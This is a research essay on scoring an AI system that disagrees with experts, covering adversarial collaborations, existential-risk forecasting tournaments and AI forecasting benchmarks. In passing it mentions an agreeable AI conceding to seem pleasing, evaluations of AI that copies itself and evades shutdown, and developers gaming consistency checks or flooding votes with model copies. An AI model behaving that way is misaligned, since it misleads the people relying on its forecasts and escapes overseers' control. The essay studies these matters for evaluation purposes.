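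Joint experiments between rivals could not settle the whole field of consciousness research. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that they take years, cost millions and cover only a few theories at a time, and that theorists may revise their theories faster than anyone can eliminate them. The New York Times cites a survey that counted 29 theories of consciousness in 2021, so comparing every pair would take 406 studies.

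### How often joint experiments settle a dispute

Nobody knows how often adversarial collaborations change the participants' beliefs. The best evidence comes from *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025). Isch and colleagues searched for published adversarial collaborations in 2022 and contacted 87 participants, of whom 29 replied, from 13 projects. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

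No one reported that the results had favoured the other side, although five people complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat. Stubbornness might explain this, but the three arbiters who replied, who had less reason for bias, said that both sides had usually been partly right, in different circumstances, and had exaggerated their claims beforehand. The dispute between Latham and Erez ended in much the same way.

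Most participants still thought the joint study was better than their usual work, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing another. But all of them had finished or nearly finished a project. Isch and colleagues heard from nobody who had given up on one, and scholars who suspect their theory is weak may never start. The 34% therefore can't serve as a success rate, even for changing minds.

Famous bets and experiments are worse evidence of how often such tests are decisive, because people tend to remember the decisive ones. Suppose scientists name 100 tests in advance and 20 turn out to be decisive. If people still talk about 18 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80, then 82% of the remembered tests were decisive, although the true rate is 20%. Poisson's bright spot proves that a test chosen in advance can separate two theories almost completely, but the director can't use it to estimate how likely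 that is in cardiology.

The failures are more useful to him because they show what goes wrong. Simon and Ehrlich bet on something too noisy, and then couldn't agree on a better question. The eclipse astronomers had no rule, set in advance, for handling bad data, and COGITATE's rivals could both fail because nobody had asked them for probabilities. Even a well-designed project may be too small. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* warns that one or two joint experiments won't resolve a debate that has lasted a decade.

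### What an AI dissenter would share with human rivals

The director doesn't need the losing side to concede. He is the audience, which is what matters if Kahneman and Seth are right, and he can act on a likelihood ratio while the panel and the AI system still disagree. Most of the safeguards also work when one side is an AI system, because they constrain the experiment and don't depend on the character of the people involved. A neutral team can collect the data, and both sides can agree on what would count as a faulty measurement before anyone sees the results.

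Poisson's approach would be especially valuable, since an opponent who looks for absurd consequences won't pick easy predictions. Poisson could do this because Fresnel had published equations to calculate with. If an AI system gives only its 20% chance that the heart drug works, the cardiologists have nothing to derive consequences from. The director should also ask for the mechanism (perhaps the system thinks the drug stops working after a few weeks), and then let the panel look for the implication that seems most absurd.

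Astronomers had seen a bright spot of this kind a century before Fresnel, but the observation had been so thoroughly forgotten that Poisson could still think the idea absurd. Fresnel's luck in this respect is harder to reproduce with an AI system, which may have been trained on the forgotten paper and so could be recalling the result rather than predicting it.

Money and reputation are weaker incentives in bets with AI systems than in bets between human rivals. Ehrlich had to pay when he lost his bet, and people still mention it when they discuss him. An AI system may have no career to protect, and its developer could lose a bet and keep selling its other systems. Annan's experience also suggests collecting the stakes in advance and having a third party hold them.

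A long project makes this worse, because a developer would probably replace its system many times during one as long as COGITATE. When the results arrived, the company could say that the system that made the prediction was obsolete and that its successor had never shared the view. The director should decide beforehand whether the record carries over to a successor, and require the developer to keep a working copy of the original.

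He could show that copy the trial's actual result in one session and an invented opposite result in another, which no one could do with Ehrlich, and check whether it revises its belief as agreed beforehand in each case. If it explains away both results, he has found the 15-point effect in a machine, and he can find it before paying for the trial.

An AI system might also give in too easily. A concession like Koch's is informative because human rivals defend their theories stubbornly. Developers often train AI systems to be agreeable, though, and one might drop its objection as soon as a cardiologist sounded annoyed. The director would then learn nothing about the drug from its concession, so he should judge it by the probabilities it wrote down before the argument began.

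The experts may be the harder side to recruit. Scientists join these projects partly because a respected rival has challenged them, but a guideline panel gains little prestige from beating a piece of software and could lose a lot if it fails. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting a theory's less prominent supporters if its leaders refuse. For the heart drug, that could mean cardiologists who prescribe it every day but did not help write the guideline.

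## Forecasting tournaments on distant and rare outcomes

The heart trial would report within a few years, whichever side turned out to be right. A warning about a rare disaster has no such date. Suppose the AI system also tells the hospital director that his new oxygen supply has a 1% chance of causing a major fire in any given year, while the engineers who approved it say 0.1%. If the system is right, its expected lead in log score over the engineers is

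0.01 ln (0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 ln (0.99 / 0.999) ≈ 0.0141 a year

The heart trial offered 0.60 from a single result, compared with 0.0141 a year here. At that rate, the expected lead takes about 213 independent years to reach 20 to 1, whereas an ordinary disagreement needs a few dozen questions to get there.

Nearly all of the evidence for the system would come from the rare year with a fire. One fire shifts the odds tenfold in its favour, and each quiet year shifts them back by a little under 1%. Fifty quiet years multiply the odds by only 0.64, so a director who began with 10% confidence in the system's figure would still have 6.6%. Even if the system is right, there is a 61% chance that those fifty years pass without a fire. A correct dissenter will therefore probably spend decades slightly behind. (The Brier score would hardly register the dispute at all. After a quiet year the engineers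 score 0.000001 and the system 0.0001.)

The director can act without settling the argument. If he gives the system's figure a 10% chance of being right and the engineers' figure 90%, his estimate of the risk is 0.19% a year, nearly double the engineers'. That may be enough to justify better sprinklers.

### Pooling similar cases

He can shorten the wait by counting fires at other hospitals too. If 200 hospitals have the same oxygen supply, they produce 213 hospital-years of evidence in about thirteen months. The system's figure implies about two fires a year among them, compared with one every five years under the engineers' figure.

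But the hospitals must fail independently. If one supplier shipped the same faulty valve to many of them, several fires could have a single cause. With a correlation of just 0.05 between hospitals, 200 of them give about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the wait rises back to roughly twelve years.

Pooling also tests only an average. Suppose one hospital in ten has old pipes and a 10% risk of fire each year, and the rest have no risk. The pooled record would support the system's estimate of 1%, although that figure is wrong for every hospital, including the director's.

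Another option is to pool the system's warnings about unrelated things, such as bridges, banks and blood supplies. These are less likely to fail together, so 213 such warnings in a year could show whether the system is better than the relevant experts at judging rare events, though they would show much less about oxygen. Some events, such as human extinction, can't be tested this way because they can happen only once and nobody would be left to score the forecast.

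### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to score people who disagree about distant and rare events took place between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 of them were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The tournament rewarded accuracy and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

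The two groups disagreed most about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion.

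Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the tournament also asked about nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. AI had improved much faster than either group expected.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts | Likelihood ratio in the experts' favour |
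|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The same general progress in language models lay behind all four events, so the combined evidence may favour the experts by little more than the largest single ratio. If the events had been independent, the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. On climate technology, by contrast, the experts expected too much progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air,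 the experts' median forecast was 60 times too high and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. In each of these cases the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two very simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that it beat the trend forecast.

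The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Forecasts that a rare event won't happen score well until the event occurs, so the algorithms' success is poor evidence that nothing dramatic will happen by 2100. But an AI dissenter should still be compared with the algorithms as well as the experts, since a system that beats a panel of specialists but loses to a straight-line extrapolation has probably just exploited the panel's optimism.

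### Does short-run accuracy say whom to believe about 2100?

The correlations between accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-run questions and beliefs about the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped to find a link, because if the most accurate forecasters had also been the most or the least worried about extinction, that would have been a reason to lean towards their view.

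This weakens the popular argument that the experts' fears can be dismissed because superforecasters are better at forecasting and are not very worried. It equally weakens the argument that the worried experts should be believed about extinction because they saw AI progress coming. For the hospital director, this evidence suggests that a good record on three-year questions is a poor guide to which of two rivals to trust about the next seventy-five years.

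The study compared forecasters' accuracy with their opinions. Equally skilled people can hold different opinions if the evidence is limited enough, and nobody has measured anyone's accuracy about 2100, so the result doesn't mean that forecasting skill is useless over long periods.

The test was also rather weak. With only 38 questions, many of them related, luck accounts for much of each person's score. Suppose skill has a correlation of 0.3 with lower estimates of risk, but only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects skill. The observed correlation would then be about 0.15, and the result would not be significant about half the time in a study with 169 people. Participants were also unusually able, which makes it harder to see what difference ability makes.

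The choice of questions matters even more. The organisers picked them to cover many subjects, and Rosenberg and colleagues note that superforecasters and experts often agreed about AI in the short term while disagreeing about extinction. If two views imply the same forecasts for 2025, they will score the same however many questions there are. Some questions that resolve in 2030 may distinguish the views better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%, so a positive answer would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a negative one would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

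Karger and colleagues suggest another reason for the deadlock, which is that people may look for evidence that confirms their view when there is little risk of being embarrassed by a wrong forecast. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. This pattern is weak evidence about anyone's motives, because it would appear both if people made bold forecasts only when nobody could check them and if they sincerely thought that the danger begins when AI becomes much more capable.

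### Searching for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find near-term questions that bear on the long-run dispute over whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project.

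Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants 31. They argued on an online forum and in moderated video calls, where each participant had to summarise the other's view. In a survey afterwards, each side's list of its opponents' arguments largely matched the opponents' own list. Yet the sceptics' median estimate moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

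The main product was a list of cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change the minds of the parties to a dispute. Nearly all the questions had to resolve by 2030. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, then wrote four questions more carefully, and participants spent about an hour on each of these. For every question, participants gave the probability of the event and their estimate of the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers calculated the estimate each person should have if it didn't happen.

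To rank the questions, they used two measures. What they call the value of information is really expected information gain: how much an answer would change *one* person's belief, on average, whether or not it affects any decision. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and in that case she would raise her estimate to 28%. Her present estimate has to equal the average of the two she might hold later, so otherwise she must lower it to 15.7%:

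0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

Learning the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty on average, where an infallible crystal ball would remove all of it.

The value of discrimination measures how far an answer would bring *two* people together. If one person gives the catastrophe a probability of *a* and the other *b*, their disagreement is

(a − b) × log₁₀ (odds of a / odds of b)

The disagreement between two forecasters is the sum of what each would gain in log score by adopting the other's forecast if the other is right. A question's value of discrimination is their current disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer. It is negative if they should expect the answer to increase their disagreement.

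The table shows the median answers to some of the questions. (Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row need not fit together as one person's would.)

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
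| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Questions that people often argue about, such as economic growth, were worthless to the median person on both sides. For each group, the most valuable question resolving by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because those people would change their minds only if surprising evidence had turned up. But this kind of crux is awkward for the director, because if every cardiologist waits for other cardiologists to change their minds, the profession could take a long time to change its view.

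The rankings are rough. With only 11 people in each group, chance decided much of the order, especially among the sceptics' lower-ranked questions.

### Why one of the best cruxes closed only 5% of the gap

The question in the first row of the table did the most to bring the groups together. Its evaluator would be METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a project with similar aims. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and worked through the median pair.

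1. "Blake", a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and "Yael", who was concerned, put it at 22.9%. The gap was 22.7 percentage points.
2. If evaluators did find the capabilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so the gap would *grow* to about 30 points.
3. If they didn't, Blake would go to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, a gap of about 19 points.
4. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. Averaging their odds geometrically gives 22%.
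5. Weighted by that 22%, their disagreement should fall by 5.35%.

(Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48. Weighting the two gaps directly gives about 21.7 points, because the 5.35% comes from the logarithmic measure.)

The expected agreement comes from Yael becoming less worried after some quiet years. Neither outcome would lead the two to agree on a figure in the middle.

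Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect to become much more worried, since a 10% chance of later reaching 1% would already account for the full 0.1%. Another is that seventy years remain after 2030.

The groups also disagreed about what the events would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an ideal crux, in which two people give very different probabilities to a burst of economic growth but agree that extinction would be very likely if it happened and very unlikely if it didn't. Learning whether the growth happened would then settle almost all of their disagreement. In the study, a finding of dangerous capabilities would have left the median sceptic at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. One sceptic explained beforehand that the capabilities might exist in a very weak form, and that discovering them would probably lead people to build better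 safeguards.

Part of the dispute was about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the concerned participants 40%. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450, so events before 2030 are unlikely to settle the disagreement about timing.

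There may be better cruxes that nobody thought of. The participants also didn't say how they would react if several surprising things happened together, which could change their views much more than any one event alone.

However, the 5% figure understates what an onlooker could learn, because the value of discrimination measures whether the participants will agree, whereas the director needs to know whose forecasts did better. The median concerned participant gave the capability finding a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. A positive finding would favour the concerned group's forecast by 25 to 1, and its absence would favour the sceptics' by 1.3 to 1. If 25% is correct, the expected lead is 0.60, the same as for the heart trial.

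That would be strong evidence about who understands AI in the 2020s. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) leaves open whether it should carry over to 2100, and the near-zero correlations in the earlier tournament are a reason for caution. One sceptic thought the answer hardly mattered for policy, because a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity calls for the same response as a 25% chance.

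### Near-term indicators and conditional trees

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Researchers have proposed several ways to score forecasters sooner. The choice among them matters for testing AI dissent, because some would reward an AI for agreeing with everyone else rather than for being right.

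Near-term indicators can reward a dissenting system, because events decide who wins. Suppose oxygen leaks are ten times as common as fires, so that the system expects a leak in 10% of years and the engineers expect one in 1%. The system's expected lead rises to 0.144 a year, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes 21 years instead of the 213 needed with fires alone. But this assumes that both sides think one leak in ten leads to a fire. If the engineers agree that leaks are common but say that alarms catch nearly all of them, a leak won't show which side is right about fires, and the parties would have to test the alarms.

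A dissenter may also choose an indicator on which it is sure to win but which has little to do with the disaster. Both sides should therefore again say beforehand how much the result would change their estimates of the final risk.

A tree of conditional forecasts does this for a whole chain of events. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI Conditional Trees project uses AI experts' forecasts to look for the tree that is most informative about AI risk. In an invented example, a catastrophe can happen only if event A is followed by event B:

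| | A by 2030 | B by 2045, if A happens | Catastrophe by 2100, if both happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenter | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Experts | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |

The totals differ by a factor of 200, which the tree breaks down into a factor of 5 at the first step, 8 at the second and 5 at the third. In 2030 the observers can score the first step. If A happens, that result favours the dissenter by a likelihood ratio of 5, and the two totals become 40% and 1%. The gap in percentage points roughly doubles, even though an observer now has good reason to move towards the dissenter's view.

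With a tree, a correct dissenter can therefore score well early if it disagrees about the early steps. If all its disagreement is in the last column, the director can see from the tree that he would have to wait until 2100. Many branches never get a score, because if A doesn't happen, nobody learns who was right about what would have followed.

The people who draw the tree have a lot of power over what gets tested. Experts will naturally include the routes to disaster that they consider plausible, but a dissenting AI may be worried about a route that none of them has thought of. The AI must be able to add branches, or the tree will test it only on the experts' understanding of the problem.

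### Scores based on what other people say

Another approach scores forecasts against other people's answers instead of the missing outcome. Karger, Tetlock and others have developed reciprocal scoring, which rewards each of two separate teams of forecasters for predicting the other's median forecast. If both teams are skilled and can't communicate, each may do best by looking for the truth, since the other is probably doing the same.

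This method penalizes a lone dissenter for reporting its own view. An AI system that believes the risk is 20%, but knows that the experts will say 0.1%, gets its best score by saying 0.1%. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk in the tournament overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Scoring them on those predictions would have marked them down whether or not they were right about AI.

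The exercise is still useful as a separate test. A system that can predict what cardiologists will say, and roughly why, at least isn't disagreeing because it missed their argument. The director should ask for this prediction in addition to the system's own forecast, and score the two independently.

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy found a cleverer use for such predictions: picking the answer that is more popular than people predicted. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and how many others would say yes. Most people wrongly say yes. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg usually realise that most people will get it wrong, so they predict many yeses too. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, and the method picks it.

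This method can reward a correct minority, which reciprocal scoring fails to do. Suppose 30 in 100 cardiologists privately doubt the heart drug, while the average prediction is that 15 will. The method would favor the doubters' answer. But it needs an informed minority inside the group, and an AI system that has found something entirely new would have no experts who agree with it. If nobody expects any votes for the system's view, its own vote makes the view "surprisingly" popular, but any crank could win the same way. A developer could also add votes by entering a thousand copies of its system. The method seems better for finding out whether some experts already share the system's doubts.

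Markets can also pay out without an outcome. In 2023 Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen proposed a prediction market that stops at a random time and pays traders based on how their forecasts compare with that of a later, better-informed trader. Honest forecasting can be the best strategy in this market, provided that later traders learn from earlier ones.

Suppose the price stands at the experts' 0.1% and the AI system moves it to its own 20%. With a log score, the system gains about 0.88 if the final trader agrees with it and loses about 0.22 if the final trader goes back to 0.1%. It should make that move only if it expects at least a one-in-five chance of convincing the final trader. If the chance is smaller, it does better to choose a lower figure, close to the average forecast it expects from the final trader.

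This kind of market can reward a dissenter whose evidence persuades people, but it can't distinguish evidence from eloquence. That is a serious fault in a test that is meant to work no matter how persuasive the AI system is. The market might work if the final trader could check the evidence, for example by rerunning a calculation.

### Consistency checks

Fluri and colleagues proposed testing forecasters by looking for sets of answers that can't all be right, which requires neither a known outcome nor other people's opinions. The chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%. Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. And if a quantity can move in only one direction, forecasts for later dates must follow that direction, so the predicted world record for the 100 metres can't get slower. The researchers tested the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in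 2023, and the models often failed these checks.

The director can apply the same idea to the oxygen supply. If the AI system estimates the risk of fire at 1% every year, it has to put the chance of at least one fire by 2100 at a little over 50%. If it gives 10% for the chance by 2100, at least one of its two answers is wrong, though he can't tell which.

Human forecasters benefit from such checks too. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study put the risk of catastrophe at 0.000001%. He then said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change his forecast, almost certainly upwards. He realised that his forecast must already be too low, and multiplied it by ten.

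Consistency checks don't push a dissenting system towards the consensus, because they don't compare its forecasts with anyone else's. They also can't reward it for being right. A system that gives every coin toss and every new drug a 50% chance of success passes the simplest checks, even though its forecasts can't distinguish drugs that work from drugs that don't. A failed check also doesn't prove that the experts are right. Fluri and colleagues found positions in which a chess engine that plays far better than any human put White's chance of winning at 1%, then at 71% after they rotated the board.

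In 2024, Daniel Paleka, Florian Tramèr and others made the method more systematic by measuring an inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. If a system gives a 60% chance that the heart trial will be positive and a 60% chance that it won't be, a trader can sell it a bet that pays €1 on each outcome for 60 cents apiece, collect €1.20 and pay out only €1. The researchers also found that language models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

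This makes consistency a useful early sign of general forecasting skill. But a correlation across many models and routine questions is weak evidence for one model's claim about a rare disaster, and it could disappear if developers train their models to pass consistency checks. A developer can make forecasts consistent without making them more accurate, for instance by having software adjust the numbers until they add up.

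The experts should run the checks for contradictions, because they have a motive to look hard. With the chess engine, a targeted search found up to 40 times as many serious contradictions as random testing did. The experts should then answer the same questions, because their own forecasts may contradict one another just as badly.

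## How AI forecasts have scored against human forecasters and events

Showing that a forecaster is good requires comparing its predictions with events, although consistency checks can expose a bad one sooner. Several public contests now score AI systems and people on events that resolve within weeks or months. The best systems have roughly caught up with skilled human forecasters in average accuracy. The hospital director, however, needs to know how often a system is right specifically when it contradicts the experts.

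### ForecastBench

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Software generates the *dataset* questions by filling in templates with figures from sources such as Yahoo! Finance, Wikipedia and databases of economic statistics. A typical one might be whether a share price will be higher next month than it is today. *Market* questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and are about particular events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, thinks market questions are in some ways the better test of human-like skill, because language models are unusually well suited to looking up data and working out base rates.

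The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, the best of the three, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to produce a final forecast. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In preliminary results, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

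"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if its system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is weak evidence that they are slightly less accurate than the superforecasters.

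The superforecasters in the comparison last gave forecasts in 2024, and the newer AI systems have answered none of the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore compares the two groups by statistical extrapolation, which it says grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects that nobody has yet run a proper contest. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, he asks for one in which both sides have the same questions, starting time, access to information and scoring rules. His company has an obvious interest in the result, but he is right that only such a contest could show which side is better.

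A bigger problem with using the market questions to test dissent is that a forecaster can score well on them without disagreeing with the market. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's market scores, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it, so a program that repeated the price would have outscored 84% of them.

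### The Metaculus contests

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a tournament for AI systems, or bots, every four months and has hand-picked professional forecasters answer some of the same questions (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that luck could easily explain.

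Metaculus's points are roughly a lead in log score multiplied by 100, so one can use them to calculate how many questions are needed for an expected lead of 20 to 1.

| Season | Bots' average lead over professionals (points) | Questions for the professionals to lead by 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 27 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 34 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 17 |
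| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 15 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 240 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about 1,150 |

The ten bots were the best of 274, and if Metaculus picked them by their results in the same season, some were merely lucky. A team of all 274 lost by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, human or bot. In spring 2026 humans took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Metaculus forecasters then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, and one did. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that bots came first, second and fifth in September. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. (The next Cup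 runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus (2026).)

A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck has a lot to do with who wins, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. But the trend is hard to dismiss. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close.

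*AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, cites an autumn 2025 survey of bot developers. Among the winning bots, keeping forecasts between a fixed minimum and maximum was the practice that best separated the stronger from the weaker. Such limits are sensible in a short contest, where one confident mistake can ruin a score, but they would be a serious handicap in disputes about rare disasters. For example, a bot that never goes below 2% can't distinguish a 1% chance that a hospital's oxygen supply will cause a fire from a 0.1% chance.

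### Accuracy where the forecasts differ

An AI system can have a good average score and still forecast badly when it disagrees with experts. Suppose a system and a panel of experts answer 1,000 questions. On 950 of them they give identical forecasts, with an average Brier score of 0.10. On the other 50 the panel says 80% and the system says 20%, and the events happen 80% of the time. The overall scores are fairly close, at 0.103 for the panel and 0.121 for the system. But on the 50 questions where following the system would have changed the forecast, it scored 0.52, about twice as bad as answering 50% every time.

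The director could ask for the scores on those 50 questions alone. He could also ask how much the system's forecasts improve the panel's when someone combines them. Let *q* be the panel's forecast of an event and *p* the system's. A mixture of the two is

q + w (p − q)

where the weight *w* is 0 if the director ignores the system and 1 if he ignores the panel. The best weight is the one that would have given the mixture the lowest average Brier score on past questions. It measures how far the outcomes tended to lie from the panel's forecast in the system's direction. A little algebra gives

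w = 1/2 − (system's Brier score − panel's Brier score) / (2 × average of (p − q)²)

In the example, the scores differ by 0.018 and the average squared gap between the forecasts is also 0.018, so the best weight for the system's forecast is zero and the director should ignore the system whenever it dissents.

If a system and the experts have equal Brier scores on the same questions, the formula gives a best weight of exactly one half, however rarely they disagree. When the system dissents, the director should then, on average, move halfway from the experts' forecast to the system's. ForecastBench results can't justify this, because its superforecasters and its newer AI systems answered different questions.

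The best evidence on this point comes from the hedge fund Bridgewater. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten AI agents each search the news and make a forecast. A supervising agent then looks for disagreements among the forecasts and runs further searches to resolve them. The researchers tested the system on 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology from a busy prediction market, without showing it the market's prices.

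| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| AI system | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| Mixture of the two | 0.106 |

The AI system's forecasts were less accurate than the market's, but combining the two gave better forecasts than the market alone. The best mixture gave the system a weight of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.47). These figures imply that the two forecasts typically differed by about 21 percentage points, which is too much for the system to have been only guessing the market price and adjusting it slightly.

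If the same weight applied to the heart trial, the director would move a third of the way from the panel's 72.5% chance of a positive result towards the system's 20%, to about 55%. The ends of the confidence interval would give 66% and 48%.

On a much smaller set of 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the system's weight was 0.87, and mixing in the market price didn't improve its forecasts. An AI system's dissent may be worth more against a careless consensus than against a careful one, but the confidence interval for that weight runs from 0.42 to 1, so this is only a guess.

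One reason to discount these results is that Bridgewater was testing its own product. Another is that the 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each used on five dates, so many share an outcome. Most of the testing also took place after the events. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information, though they found that this barely affected the scores. On 64 markets that closed after the system made its forecasts, it scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, but the sample is too small to show which was more accurate.

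A single weight also averages over very different kinds of disagreement, some of which may only reflect hedging. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge towards 50%, for instance by giving 60% when 85% would be right. They correct for this by multiplying the log odds by 1.73, which turns 60% into 67%. If a panel forecasts 90% and an uncorrected system gives 65%, hedging may explain the whole gap. It can't explain the 20% that the AI system gave the heart drug, because hedging wouldn't move a forecast past 50%.

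Market prices also beat the models in a later test. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 230 past events to 12 language models, which could search only the news available on each date. All 12 did worse than the market prices of the time. The best model had a Brier score of 0.546, against 0.498 for the market. Both scores are high because most questions had several possible answers, and the squared errors for each answer are added together. By the formula above, each model would get less than half the weight in a disagreement with the market.

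Betting profits measure dissent more directly, since a trader who agrees with the price has no reason to bet. The company FutureSearch bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI system's forecast differs from the price. Hindustan Times reports that its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September 2026, and that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But journalists hear about the winners, and nobody has counted how many similar systems lost their stake.

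The profits may also come mostly from prices that few people were watching. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI systems do well partly because they can check hundreds of markets a week for mistakes, including markets too small to be worth a person's time. Preseen's developer admitted that his system had already made the easy profits. A treatment guideline that cardiologists have argued over for years probably has fewer overlooked mistakes.

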